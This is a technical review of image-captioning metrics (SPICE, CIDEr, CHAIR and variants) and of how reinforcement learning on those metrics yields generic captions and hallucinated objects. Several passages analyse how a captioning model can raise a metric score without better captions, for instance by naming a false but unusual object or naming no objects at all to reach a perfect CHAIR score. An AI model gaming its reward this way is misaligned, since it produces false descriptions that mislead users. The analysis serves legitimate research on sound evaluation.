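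The test favoured the detector because Wang and colleagues compared the captions with Visual Genome annotations instead of COCO's references. Visual Genome has detailed human labels for the objects, attributes and relations in each image. These include walls, ground and sky, which people often leave out of a one-sentence caption. With ordinary reference captions, the detector's margin over the captioning model would probably have been smaller, or reversed. Even so, the experiment shows that a list of nouns can score well on SPICE.

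One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that SPICE gives every concept the same weight. Correctly naming a tree raises the score as much as correctly naming a gazebo. When a model is uncertain, "tree" is a much better guess, because trees are more common and the reward for being right is the same. CIDEr's IDF weights, by contrast, give more credit for a correct rare word.

### SPICE-U

Their remedy, SPICE-U, adds a measure of uniqueness. The uniqueness of a concept is the share of images that do not contain it:

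Un(p) = number of images without p / number of images

Trees appear in 28,186 of the 113,287 images in COCO's usual training set, so the uniqueness of "tree" is 0.75. The uniqueness of a whole caption, Un(P), starts as the sum over its concepts. Wang and colleagues did not use this sum directly because it grows with every concept added and would encourage models to invent unusual objects. They compare it instead with what the caption could have named. They take every set A that has as many concepts as the caption and draws them from the caption and the references together, and then compute

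Uniq(P) = (Un(P) − min Un(A)) / (max Un(A) − min Un(A))

This is 1 for the most unusual selection available and 0 for the most ordinary. SPICE-U is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

SPICE-U = 2 × SPICE × Uniq / (SPICE + Uniq)

In their example, an image contains a person (uniqueness 0.75), a table (0.87) and an elephant (0.98). A caption that names only one of these, whichever it is, scores 0.5 on SPICE. On SPICE-U, "There is an elephant" scores 0.67, "There is a table" scores 0.51 and "There is a person" scores 0. The ten-class detector no longer beats the captioning model on SPICE-U.

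SPICE-U does not penalize repetition or check grammar. Both of its parts work on sets of concepts, so mentioning the elephant five times gives the same score as mentioning it once.

SPICE-U may also reward a model for naming unusual objects that aren't in the image. Wang and colleagues write that a false but unusual object earns no extra reward, but this is true only when the caption names no other object, because its SPICE score is then zero. Suppose the caption for the elephant image correctly names a person but also names a giraffe, and "giraffe" has a uniqueness of 0.99. Its SPICE score is 2/5 = 0.4. Its total uniqueness is 1.74, while the possible totals range from 1.62 to 1.97, so Uniq is 0.12/0.35 = 0.34 and SPICE-U is 0.37. A caption that correctly names the person and the table has a SPICE score of 0.8, but they are the most ordinary pair available, so its Uniq and SPICE-U are both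 0. A model trained on SPICE-U could therefore raise its score by replacing the table with the giraffe.

Wang and colleagues did not train a model on SPICE-U, so their results don't show whether this would happen. They used it to evaluate a different way of choosing captions. They generated ten captions with a trained model, then used a formula to pick one that was probable given the image but not too probable as a sentence in general. For one model, this raised SPICE-U from 23.7 to 25.3 (multiplied by 100) and left SPICE almost unchanged, while CIDEr fell from 108.1 to 106.4.

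## Captions that fit many images

Training on CIDEr tends to produce safe captions with few telling details, even though CIDEr's IDF weights give extra credit for naming something unusual, much as SPICE-U does. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) show four different photographs that a CIDEr-trained Transformer captioned identically. The caption left out "docked" and "tied", which would have told some of the photographs apart and which the model never used anywhere in the evaluation.

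### Measuring distinctiveness

A generic caption is usually true of its image, so the problem appears only when one compares the caption with other images. The most common measure is recall at K (R@K). A separate retrieval model, trained to match text with images, ranks all the test images by how well they fit a caption. R@K is the percentage of captions for which the right image is among the top K. If a caption fits a hundred living rooms, the model will rarely rank the right one first. The score depends on the retrieval model, and longer captions tend to score higher.

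Wang and colleagues introduced another measure, CIDErBtw ("between-set CIDEr"), in *Compare and Reweight*. It is a caption's average CIDEr score against the 25 references for the five images most similar to its own, and lower is better. Their SCST model gave two different living rooms the same caption, and that caption scored 141.5 for one and 174.2 for the other. The human captions printed in the paper for these rooms scored between 31.2 and 73.0.

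In *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out a serious weakness of CIDErBtw. A random caption has little in common with any reference, so it counts as distinctive. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing models with similar CIDEr scores.

In *Compare and Reweight*, the two measures give different pictures of what SCST does. Each cell shows the score after cross-entropy training and then after SCST, for four models from the simplest (FC) to the most capable:

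| Model | CIDEr | CIDErBtw (lower is better) | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 97.9 → 104.4 | 83.4 → 90.1 | 15.4 → 11.4 |
| Att2in | 110.0 → 118.0 | 83.2 → 87.4 | 17.4 → 16.0 |
| UpDown | 111.3 → 121.9 | 79.5 → 86.8 | 20.1 → 18.5 |
| Transformer | 110.1 → 125.1 | 81.0 → 86.7 | 21.5 → 23.4 |

Wang and colleagues write that SCST makes captions less distinctive on both measures, but the Transformer's R@1 rose. The model's captions moved 5.7 points closer to the references of similar images, but 15 points closer to the references of their own images.

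A third measure is the number of different words a model uses across all its test captions. This number fell after training on CIDEr in every model that Honda and colleagues compared. Out of 9,487 available words, Att2in used 689 after cross-entropy training alone and 445 after training on CIDEr. UpDown went from 878 to 577, and the Transformer from 935 to 753. The Transformer's R@1 was almost the same either way, at 26.5 and 26.6, so whether training on CIDEr makes captions less distinctive depends on the model.

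### Why IDF does not protect rare words

Training on CIDEr discards rare words even though IDF gives them more weight, partly because CIDEr compares captions by cosine similarity. Suppose a photograph shows a dachshund on a couch, and every reference names the animal and the couch, with no other words that carry weight. Let the IDF be 3 for "dog", 4 for "couch" and 7 for "dachshund", and consider only the single-word part of CIDEr.

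A reference with "dog" has a vector of length √(9 + 16) = 5, and one with "dachshund" has length √(49 + 16) = 8.06. A caption scores 1 against a reference that uses the same word for the animal. Against a reference that uses the other word, only "couch" matches, so the score is 16 / (5 × 8.06) = 0.40.

The 0.40 is the same whether the caption says "dog" and the reference says "dachshund" or the reverse. If three of the five annotators wrote "dog", a caption with "dog" averages (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.40) / 5 = 0.76, and one with "dachshund" averages 0.64. If three wrote "dachshund", the two scores swap. The rare word's higher IDF does not change which caption scores higher, because it lengthens the caption's vector as well as adding to the matches. The caption with the word most annotators used scores higher, and most people write "dog".

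The specific word is also riskier. Suppose three of five annotators name the breed, but the model is uncertain which breed it is. If the dog is a beagle, and "beagle" also has an IDF of 7, a caption with "dachshund" averages only 0.31, while one with "dog" gets 0.64 whatever the breed. "Dachshund" has the higher expected score only if it has at least a 73% chance of being right. If four of the five annotators name the breed, a 40% chance is enough.

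Adding a detail is different from replacing a word, and here IDF does help. Take the caption "a dog on a couch", with a vector of length 5, and suppose that all the references contain both nouns, along with other words, and have vectors of equal length. Let q be the share of references that the model can expect to contain some further word. This is the model's chance of being right about the detail times the share of annotators who mention it when it is there. Adding a word with an IDF of w raises the expected score if

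(25 + q w²) / √(25 + w²) > 5

| IDF of the added word | Share of references needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 35% |

A rare word needs less support than a common one to raise the score. Suppose two of five annotators mention a blanket, and "blanket" has an IDF of 6. If the model assigns a 100% probability to the blanket being there, q is 40% and mentioning it raises the score. If the model assigns only 80%, q falls to 32% and leaving the blanket out scores higher. A word with an IDF of 2 would lower the score even at a q of 40%.

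So CIDEr does not always favour the common word. It favours whatever a large share of annotators will probably have written, and few rare words meet that standard. Honda and colleagues counted the words in test captions that appear in none of the image's references. There were 7,824 in the captions of the CIDEr-trained Transformer and 17,963 in the same number of human captions, whose average CIDEr score was 88.4. (Each human caption had one reference fewer to match, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is.)

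Correct details can greatly lower a caption's CIDEr score. For one photograph, "a dog laying on top of a couch" scores 133.3, and "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion" scores 38.7. Both fit the image, but none of the references contains the second caption's less common words. In another case, two of the five references mention that a field is dry, but "a herd of cattle grazing on a dry grass field" still scores only 74.0, against 172.2 for "a herd of cows grazing in a field of grass". Some of that difference must come from "cattle" and the changed word order.

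### Words the model stops trying

Honda and colleagues blame the training method rather than the reward. A policy gradient can only reinforce words that the model samples. Even before reinforcement learning, text generators give too much probability to common words. SCST then samples and rewards those words, which lowers the probability of rare words, so the model samples them even less often in the next round.

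For example, if the right word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at its position, and the model samples one caption per image on each of 25 passes through the data, the word has about a 2.5% chance of ever being sampled for that image. The model could still learn the word from other images, but the odds are the same for each of them.

If the reward causes models to write captions that fit many images, more distinctive captions should score lower on CIDEr. If sampling is the cause, training fails to sample distinctive captions that would have scored higher, and a better method could improve both distinctiveness and CIDEr.

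Studies of diversity, the variety among several captions for one image, are relevant here, although diversity differs from distinctiveness. Five ways of saying "a living room with a couch" are diverse, but none picks out a particular living room.

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, measure diversity with a score they call Self-CIDEr. They compute the CIDEr similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between every pair in a set of m captions, and arrange the values in a matrix. From its eigenvalues, of which λ₁ is the largest, they calculate

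r = √λ₁ / Σᵢ √λᵢ

diversity = −log_m(r)

If all the captions are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so r is 1 and the diversity is 0. If they have no weighted n-grams in common, all the eigenvalues are equal, so r is 1/m and the diversity is 1. Two captions with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a diversity of 0.66. On 100 images, Self-CIDEr correlated at 0.62 with people's ratings of diversity.

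Wang and Chan sampled ten captions per image from Att2in. After cross-entropy training, the ten captions were nearly always completely different, and many were inaccurate. After training on CIDEr, they were almost always the same. Training on both objectives gave results in between, and with the right balance the captions came close to human ones in both accuracy and diversity.

This could simply mean that the CIDEr-trained model is more confident, as Rennie and colleagues' models were after SCST. If confidence fully explained the effect, raising the sampling temperature could undo it. The temperature T divides the model's logits before the model converts them to probabilities, so a higher T flattens the distribution and makes unlikely words more probable.

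Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, raised the sampling temperature of a CIDEr-trained model. Its captions became more varied, but its trade-off between diversity and accuracy was worse than that of the cross-entropy model. The same was true for every other decoding method they tested, including beam search. Training on CIDEr must therefore have changed which words the model ranks as likely, not only how much probability it gives to the top-ranked words.

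Honda and colleagues found something similar with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 95%. It raised the Transformer's vocabulary from 753 words to 1,053, but R@1 rose only from 26.6 to 26.9. Sampling more freely easily enlarges the vocabulary. When Luo and Shakhnarovich raised the temperature of a simple cross-entropy model from 0.33 to 1, its vocabulary grew from 1,219 words to 4,875, but its SPICE score fell from 18.7 to 14.4.

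### Giving distinctive references more weight

CIDEr gives all five references an equal say, so one remedy is to listen more to the distinctive ones. In *Compare and Reweight*, Wang and colleagues compute the CIDErBtw score vᵢ of each reference and give it the weight

wᵢ = 1.5 − α vᵢ / max(v)

With α = 0.75, the most generic of an image's references has a weight of 0.75, and one with half its CIDErBtw score has a weight of 1.125. The weights apply both in cross-entropy training and in the CIDEr reward. A further version also subtracts 0.4 times the caption's own CIDErBtw score from the reward. For the Transformer, the results were:

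| Training | CIDEr | CIDErBtw | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 125.1 | 86.7 | 23.4 |
| SCST with weighted references | 128.1 | 84.7 | 24.5 |
| The same, with CIDErBtw subtracted from the reward | 127.8 | 82.7 | 26.5 |

In a user study, twenty participants saw a caption and two similar images and had to say which image the caption described. They were right 75.2% of the time with captions from ordinary SCST and 79.6% with captions from the reweighted version.

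Surprisingly, a method that maximises something slightly different from CIDEr achieved a higher CIDEr score than ordinary SCST, which maximises CIDEr directly. Wang and colleagues suspect that SCST gets stuck at a local optimum where the model only uses frequent words. That fits the sampling explanation, since ordinary training had missed captions that were both more distinctive and higher-scoring.

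The effect looks smaller in Honda and colleagues' comparison, where reweighting raised the Transformer's CIDEr score by only 0.5 points and its R@1 by 1.1. Reweighting raised CIDEr by 1.6 points for Att2in and 0.3 for UpDown, but longer training may account for some of the gain, because the reweighted versions of these two models trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary versions for 20.

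In *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) extended the method by giving rare words up to twice the normal weight in cross-entropy training and by training the model to avoid the captions of similar images. The vocabulary grew from 593 words with plain SCST to 695 with all the changes. The original reweighting added only ten of these words but raised R@1 by three points, so a model can evidently become more distinctive by making better use of almost the same words. The two additions enlarged the vocabulary much more, but it is unclear whether they helped distinctiveness. With all the changes, R@1 is 25.8 in the paper's main comparison and 26.7 in its step-by-step one, against 26.5 for the earlier method.

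Putting too much weight on distinctive references lowers both R@1 and CIDEr. When Wang and colleagues raised this weight, α, from 0 to 0.75, R@1 rose from 25.3 to 26.5, but at 1.25 R@1 fell to 24.5 and CIDEr dropped to 125.0.

### Restoring rare words after training

Honda and colleagues start from a CIDEr-trained model and adjust only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word. In simple fine-tuning, they train this layer for one more pass with cross-entropy on the human captions, which contain rare words that the model would never sample.

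Weighted fine-tuning multiplies the model's word probabilities by those of a frozen copy of the CIDEr-trained model, rescales them to add up to 1, and trains on the result. The loss is close to zero when the frozen copy already gives the human's word a high probability, so the model learns mainly from the human's words that the copy gives a low probability, where the loss is large. The frozen copy can be dropped after training or kept to help choose words.

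Each kind of fine-tuning took about ten minutes, compared with 81 hours for the Transformer's original reinforcement learning. The table compares both kinds with other ways of training the same Transformer. "Entailment weights" refers to another method that reweights references according to whether they logically imply the image's other references.

| Training | Different words | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
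| Cross-entropy only | 935 | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| CIDEr | 753 | 127.7 | 26.6 |
| CIDEr and cross-entropy together | 1,083 | 123.8 | 27.3 |
| CIDEr with CIDErBtw weights | 837 | 128.2 | 27.7 |
| CIDEr with entailment weights | 876 | 129.1 | 29.8 |
| CIDEr, then simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 118.7 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr, then weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 103.1 | 32.5 |
| The same, keeping the frozen copy | 1,964 | 107.3 | 33.5 |

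Both explanations seem to be partly right. The entailment weights improved R@1 by 3.2 points and CIDEr by 1.4, so ordinary training had missed some distinctiveness that was available without lowering CIDEr. (For UpDown, the same method barely changed either score.) Further gains in distinctiveness came with lower CIDEr, and the highest R@1 in the table comes with a loss of 20 CIDEr points. Not all of that loss is due to distinctiveness, though. The model trained with cross-entropy alone scores 15.5 points below the CIDEr-trained one and is no more distinctive, and fine-tuning on human captions probably reintroduces some of that gap.

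The drop in CIDEr did not seem to make the captions worse for readers. Five workers rated the captions for each of 50 images on scales of 1 to 5. The captions after weighted fine-tuning scored 4.45 for correctness and 4.84 for fluency, against 4.42 and 4.83 for the CIDEr-trained model. For distinctiveness, the workers compared each caption with the CIDEr-trained model's caption. The average rating was 3.34, where 3 meant no difference, which is a modest but statistically significant gain.

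Rare words aren't always specific. In COCO, "furniture" is rarer than "couch" and "animal" is rarer than "sheep". After weighted fine-tuning, the model described a sheep lying in a field as "an animal that is laying down on some grass". Honda and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish rare but general words from informative ones, and IDF cannot either.

### Do higher scores go with more distinctive captions?

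In *Distinctive Image Captioning via CLIP Guided Group Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared seven captioning models and found that those with higher language scores tended to be more distinctive, which seems to contradict all this. They used CLIP for retrieval, which learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs, so their R@1 scores are not comparable with those above.

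| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy → SCST | R@1, cross-entropy → SCST |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM-A3 | 107.7 → 117.0 | 11.5 → 11.0 |
| Attention | 113.0 → 123.1 | 14.7 → 14.8 |
| Up-Down | 113.1 → 124.7 | 16.1 → 15.5 |
| GCN-LSTM | 116.3 → 127.2 | 17.5 → 17.2 |
| Transformer | 116.6 → 130.0 | 18.8 → 19.6 |
| Meshed-Memory | 116.0 → 131.1 | 18.7 → 19.6 |
| X-LAN | 120.7 → 130.0 | 20.3 → 21.3 |

The results are compatible because they involve two different comparisons. Down the table, from one model to another, CIDEr and R@1 rise together, since a model that recognizes more in the image will describe it more accurately, which improves both scores. Across each row, the model stays the same and only the training changes. SCST raised CIDEr by 9 to 15 points in every model, but R@1 never moved by more than about one point, and it fell in three of the seven models. A high CIDEr score can therefore be a sign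 of a better model even if CIDEr is not a good training objective.

SCST lowered R@1 mostly in the weaker models and raised it in the three strongest, and the Transformer was also the exception in *Compare and Reweight*. As the dachshund example shows, naming a detail raises the expected CIDEr score only if the model is likely enough to be right. Models with better vision meet that condition more often, which may explain these differences, but none of these papers tested this directly.

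To make captions more distinctive, Zhang and colleagues added a term to the CIDEr reward that measures how much better a caption matches its own image than similar images, according to CLIP. For X-LAN, this raised R@1 from 21.3 to 28.1 and lowered CIDEr from 130.0 to 121.7. Across the seven models, it lowered CIDEr by 2.7 to 14.6 points. When people were shown a caption with its image and twenty similar ones, they picked the right image first 31.7% of the time with the new captions, up from 21.9% with the old ones. They also judged the new captions more accurate than the old ones more often than less accurate. Without CIDEr in the reward, R@1 rose to 32.8, but CIDEr fell to 17.4 and the captions became ungrammatical and repetitive.

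### Comparing images while writing the caption

The models described so far caption one image at a time. The 2025 method by Wang and colleagues processes six similar images together and writes a caption for each. It compares the objects detected in one image with those in the other five and gives more attention to those without a close match. Training also rewards words that appear in the image's own reference captions but not in those of the other five.

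| Model | CIDEr without → with the method | Distinctive words used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 111.7 → 107.1 | 16.8 → 19.7 |
| M² Transformer, cross-entropy | 111.8 → 109.8 | 16.4 → 18.8 |
| Transformer, SCST | 127.6 → 126.9 | 14.7 → 17.0 |
| M² Transformer, SCST | 128.9 → 127.2 | 17.3 → 18.7 |

CIDEr falls slightly, by between 0.7 and 4.6 points. The last column is weak evidence, because it counts the same kind of words that training rewards. In a more convincing user study, twenty people saw groups of six similar images and tried to find the one that a caption described. They succeeded 61.9% of the time with captions from the M² Transformer after ordinary SCST and 69.5% of the time with the new method.

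The method suits a photo album or a page of search results, where similar images are already available. To describe a single photograph, the system would first have to find similar images.

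## Captions that name objects not in the image

Extra detail can make a caption more distinctive, but it helps a reader only if it is true. Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. One model that Biten and colleagues tested added a surfboard to its caption for a photograph of a man on a beach, and another added a frisbee.

Rohrbach and colleagues designed a metric for such errors called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

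CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR covers only the 80 object classes labeled in COCO. A list of synonyms maps words to these classes, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in any reference caption. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because annotators leave many objects out of their captions, and the labels cover dining tables but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table".

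Their two captions for the woman with a phone show how the calculation works. One caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, but there is no bench in the image. The other mentions only the person and the phone. If these two captions were the whole test set, CHAIRi would be 20%, because one of the five objects mentioned is absent, and CHAIRs would be 50%, because one of the two captions mentions an absent object.

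### Hallucination before and after training on CIDEr

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models after cross-entropy training and after SCST. FC and LRCN use a single summary of the whole image. The other three use attention, and TopDown-BB applies it to regions that an object detector selects.

| Model | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
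| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

Before SCST, models with higher CIDEr scores hallucinated less. SCST raised CIDEr in every model, but it also increased hallucination in all three models with attention. The increase was largest in TopDown, which had hallucinated clearly less than FC before SCST but almost as much afterward. In FC, however, SCST slightly reduced hallucination.

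Part of the increase depends on how the models choose words after training. The table's figures come from beam search with five candidates. With one candidate, the SCST version of Att2In hallucinated in 10.8% of captions instead of 12.2%. The cross-entropy version hallucinated in 10.8% with five candidates and in more with fewer. For this model, SCST therefore seems to have increased CHAIRs only when used with beam search.

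Rohrbach and colleagues also examined a model trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. This training lowered CHAIRs, the share of captions that name an object not in the image, from 10.7% to 8.2%. It also lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3, even though people had judged the captions about as good as those written without this training.

Biten and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with two models of their own, this time without beam search. They also trained a version of each model that receives a list of the objects in the image. The list came from human labels during training and from an object detector during testing.

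| Model | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 7.7 |
| AoANet | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| UpDown with object list | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| AoANet with object list | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 |

Biten and colleagues concluded that SCST makes models hallucinate more, but their results support this less firmly than Rohrbach and colleagues' do. SCST increased hallucination in UpDown, but in AoANet it raised CHAIRs by only 0.5 points, or about 25 of the 5,000 test captions, and lowered CHAIRi. When UpDown was also given a detector's list of objects, SCST reduced hallucination. With a perfect list in place of the detector's, SCST lowered CHAIRs for both models, from 4.5% to 3.5% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 4.3% for AoANet. Reliable information about the image thus seems to prevent SCST from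 increasing hallucination.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested larger models that had first learned from millions of images with accompanying text. On COCO, SCST changed their hallucination rates by less than one point in either direction. The researchers then tried images from another dataset, NoCaps, showing kinds of object that the COCO training captions do not cover:

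| Model | Test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| VinVL Base | Unfamiliar objects | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| OFA Large | Unfamiliar objects | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

After SCST, the share of VinVL's captions with a hallucinated object rose by half on the unfamiliar images, yet CIDEr also went up. VinVL had correctly described a green waste container as having a face painted on it, but after SCST it called the face "a picture of a dog". OFA improved on COCO but got worse on the unfamiliar images, so testing on COCO alone would not have shown the decline.

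### Why a false object can raise the score

Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesised that CIDEr may not penalise hallucinated objects enough, and its formula makes this plausible.

CIDEr rewards n-grams shared with the references, and the words around a false noun usually match. For the earlier surfing photograph, where only one of the two references mentions the surfboard, "A man riding a wave" averages 542, counting the end token. Adding "on a surfboard" raises the average to 619, and adding "on a" with a wrong noun lowers it to 479. A right guess gains 77 points and a wrong one loses 63, so guessing raises the expected score if the model has more than a 45% chance of being right. With a 50% chance, training would favour naming an object even though half of the resulting captions would be false.

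Guessing an object is safer when more annotators mention it. If every reference were like the one with the surfboard, even the caption with the wrong noun would score higher than the short, accurate one.

The same threshold discourages guesses that are unlikely to match, which may explain why SCST reduced hallucination in FC. That model already made many mistakes, and some were probably such guesses. It would also explain why a perfect object list helps, because the model then rarely has to guess. This remains an inference, since none of these experiments measured the models' confidence in the objects they named.

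Likely nouns are also the ones that models hallucinate. In Rohrbach and colleagues' data, the most common hallucinated object in nearly every model was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". "Kitchen" often preceded a sink that was not there, and "laying" preceded a bed. These guesses are usually right, so the reward reinforces them, even though they cause errors in unusual scenes.

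SPICE penalizes a false object even less. In the earlier example of a caption that scores 0.20, an unmatched tuple lowers the score by only about 0.005. The reduction would be the same for an imaginary bench as for a real wristwatch that no annotator mentioned.

A false object lowers a caption's SPICE score more when it is the subject of the sentence, as with "boy" in place of "girl" in the tennis caption. Rohrbach and colleagues used the TopDown model to caption a photograph of a bed, and it produced "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. When they prevented the model from naming absent objects, it produced "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". SPICE rose from 12.1 to 23.5, but CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5.

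For individual captions, SPICE also correlated better than CIDEr with the absence of hallucination. The correlations were 0.32 for SPICE and 0.26 for CIDEr with FC, and 0.22 and 0.19 with TopDown. All four are weak, and they give little evidence about SPICE as a reward because Rohrbach and colleagues did not test a model trained on it.

CHAIR adds some of the missing information because it uses COCO's object labels. To see whether this helps predict what people like, Rohrbach and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 5 for five models' captions of 500 images, with three raters per image. They then added 1 − CHAIRi to each standard metric and calculated the correlation with the ratings:

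| Metric | Alone | With CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.304 |
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.322 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.281 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. Even the best combination leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

### What CHAIR misses

CHAIR's list of 80 object classes leaves out everyday things such as shoes and guitars, and its synonym lists group different things into the same class. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, give the example of a child playing the drums and the caption "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error, because "man" and "child" belong to the same class and "guitar" belongs to none. Likewise, a caption can call a duck a goose without penalty because both count as birds.

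Ben-Kish and colleagues built an alternative to CHAIR, called OpenCHAIR, that covers about 2,400 kinds of object. It uses a language model to compare each object in a caption with a description of the image. They checked over 400 of each metric's decisions by hand, weighting accuracy on present and hallucinated objects equally. CHAIR was 77% to 90% accurate, depending on the captioning model, and OpenCHAIR was 93% to 95% accurate. But OpenCHAIR's images are synthetic, so the two metrics were tested on different images. *ALOHa* (2024), which also uses a language model to extract objects, detected 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of COCO captions and 30.8% more on NoCaps.

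CHAIR can also report errors that do not exist, because it matches words regardless of context. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to filter out "orange" because CHAIR counted the colour as the fruit.

A more serious problem for training is that a model can get a perfect CHAIR score of 0% by naming no objects, as *OVFact* (2025) points out. The caption "There is something on something" would get that score, so CHAIR alone would be an easy reward to hack. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for truthfulness alone made captions less descriptive, and newer rewards usually combine truthfulness with some measure of coverage.

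Caption length affects CHAIR too. Each additional object mentioned is another chance to make a mistake, so CHAIRs tends to rise with length even if the model is just as accurate about each object. But CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, also rises. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, gave 12 models 25 differently worded instructions to describe the same 256 images. Both versions of CHAIR rose roughly linearly with the average length of the descriptions.

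The slopes differ so much that which model looks better can depend on description length. According to the fitted lines, InstructBLIP hallucinates in about 6% of 20-word descriptions and LLaVA in about 14%. At 100 words, the figures are 48% for InstructBLIP and 38% for LLaVA.

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Rohrbach and colleagues found that in captions of about nine words, they appeared on average at the sixth word. Chen, Yang and colleagues later found that a word's position alone predicts hallucination nearly as well as methods that inspect a model's internal signals. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, position averaged 79.7 over six models, and the best method averaged 81.3.

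### CHAIR and current vision-language models

Researchers still use CHAIR for general-purpose models that take images and text. The usual test asks for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images, so the scores are not comparable with those for one-sentence captions. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIRs scores of 51.6% for the older LLaVA-1.5, 31.6% for InternVL3.5 and 24.8% for Qwen3-VL.

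The limit on output length can change a model's CHAIR score. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran the same LLaVA-1.5 model with three limits and measured a CHAIRs of 28% at 64 tokens, 37% at 80 and 51% at 128. *VIGOR* (2026) reports CHAIR at both 64 and 512 tokens to allow this kind of comparison.

Sandhu and colleagues also modified the model to hallucinate less. CHAIRs fell from 37% to 23%, but the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects it named fell from 78% to 70%. Shorter captions do not seem to explain all of the improvement. With a 128-token limit, the modified model's captions averaged 44 words and its CHAIRs was 21.5%. With a 64-token limit, the original model's captions were fairly close in length, averaging 50 words, but its CHAIRs was 28%.

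Because of this trade-off, many papers now report coverage alongside CHAIR. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports caption length, recall (the share of real objects that the captions name) and an F-score that combines recall with precision (1 − CHAIRi). *SARGO* (2026) trains models to hallucinate less and includes coverage in one of its tests. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about which objects are present instead of writing captions.

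CHAIRs fell by half from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL, but Zohrabi and colleagues report almost the same F-score for both, 75.1 and 74.6. With precision defined as above, that implies a recall of about 67% for LLaVA-1.5 and 63% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's captions contain far fewer false claims, possibly in part because they name fewer of the objects on COCO's list.

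## Why agreement with human ratings does not make a metric a safe reward

CIDEr and SPICE both agreed well with human judges when researchers compared them, despite the failures described so far. But none of the captions in those comparisons came from a model trained to raise either metric.

### How researchers validated the two metrics

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on PASCAL-50S, a set of 1,000 photographs with 50 human captions each. They formed 4,000 pairs of captions and asked people which caption in each pair was closer to a reference caption, using 48 references per pair and three people per reference. The caption chosen most often counted as the human choice. CIDEr gave that caption the higher score in 84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

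The 84% is an average over four kinds of pair:

| Captions in the pair | CIDEr agrees with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Two human captions, one of them for another image | 99.7 |
| One human caption and one from a model | 92.1 |
| Two human captions for the image | 71.8 |
| Two model captions for the image | 72.2 |

The last row is the most relevant because reinforcement learning compares captions that a model samples for the same image. The figures for two model captions are even lower with five references, the usual number on COCO. Anderson and colleagues measured 64.6% for CIDEr and 68.2% for SPICE.

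The 84% measures how close a caption is to a typical description, not how much people like it. When Vedantam and colleagues showed people the image and asked which of two captions was better, people often chose the longer one.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on the 2015 COCO captioning competition, for which judges had answered five questions about each system's captions. Across the 15 entries and a set of human captions, they correlated each system's average score with the judges' average answers:

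| What the judges assessed | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of captions at least as good as a human one | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Share that pass for human | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 0.46 |
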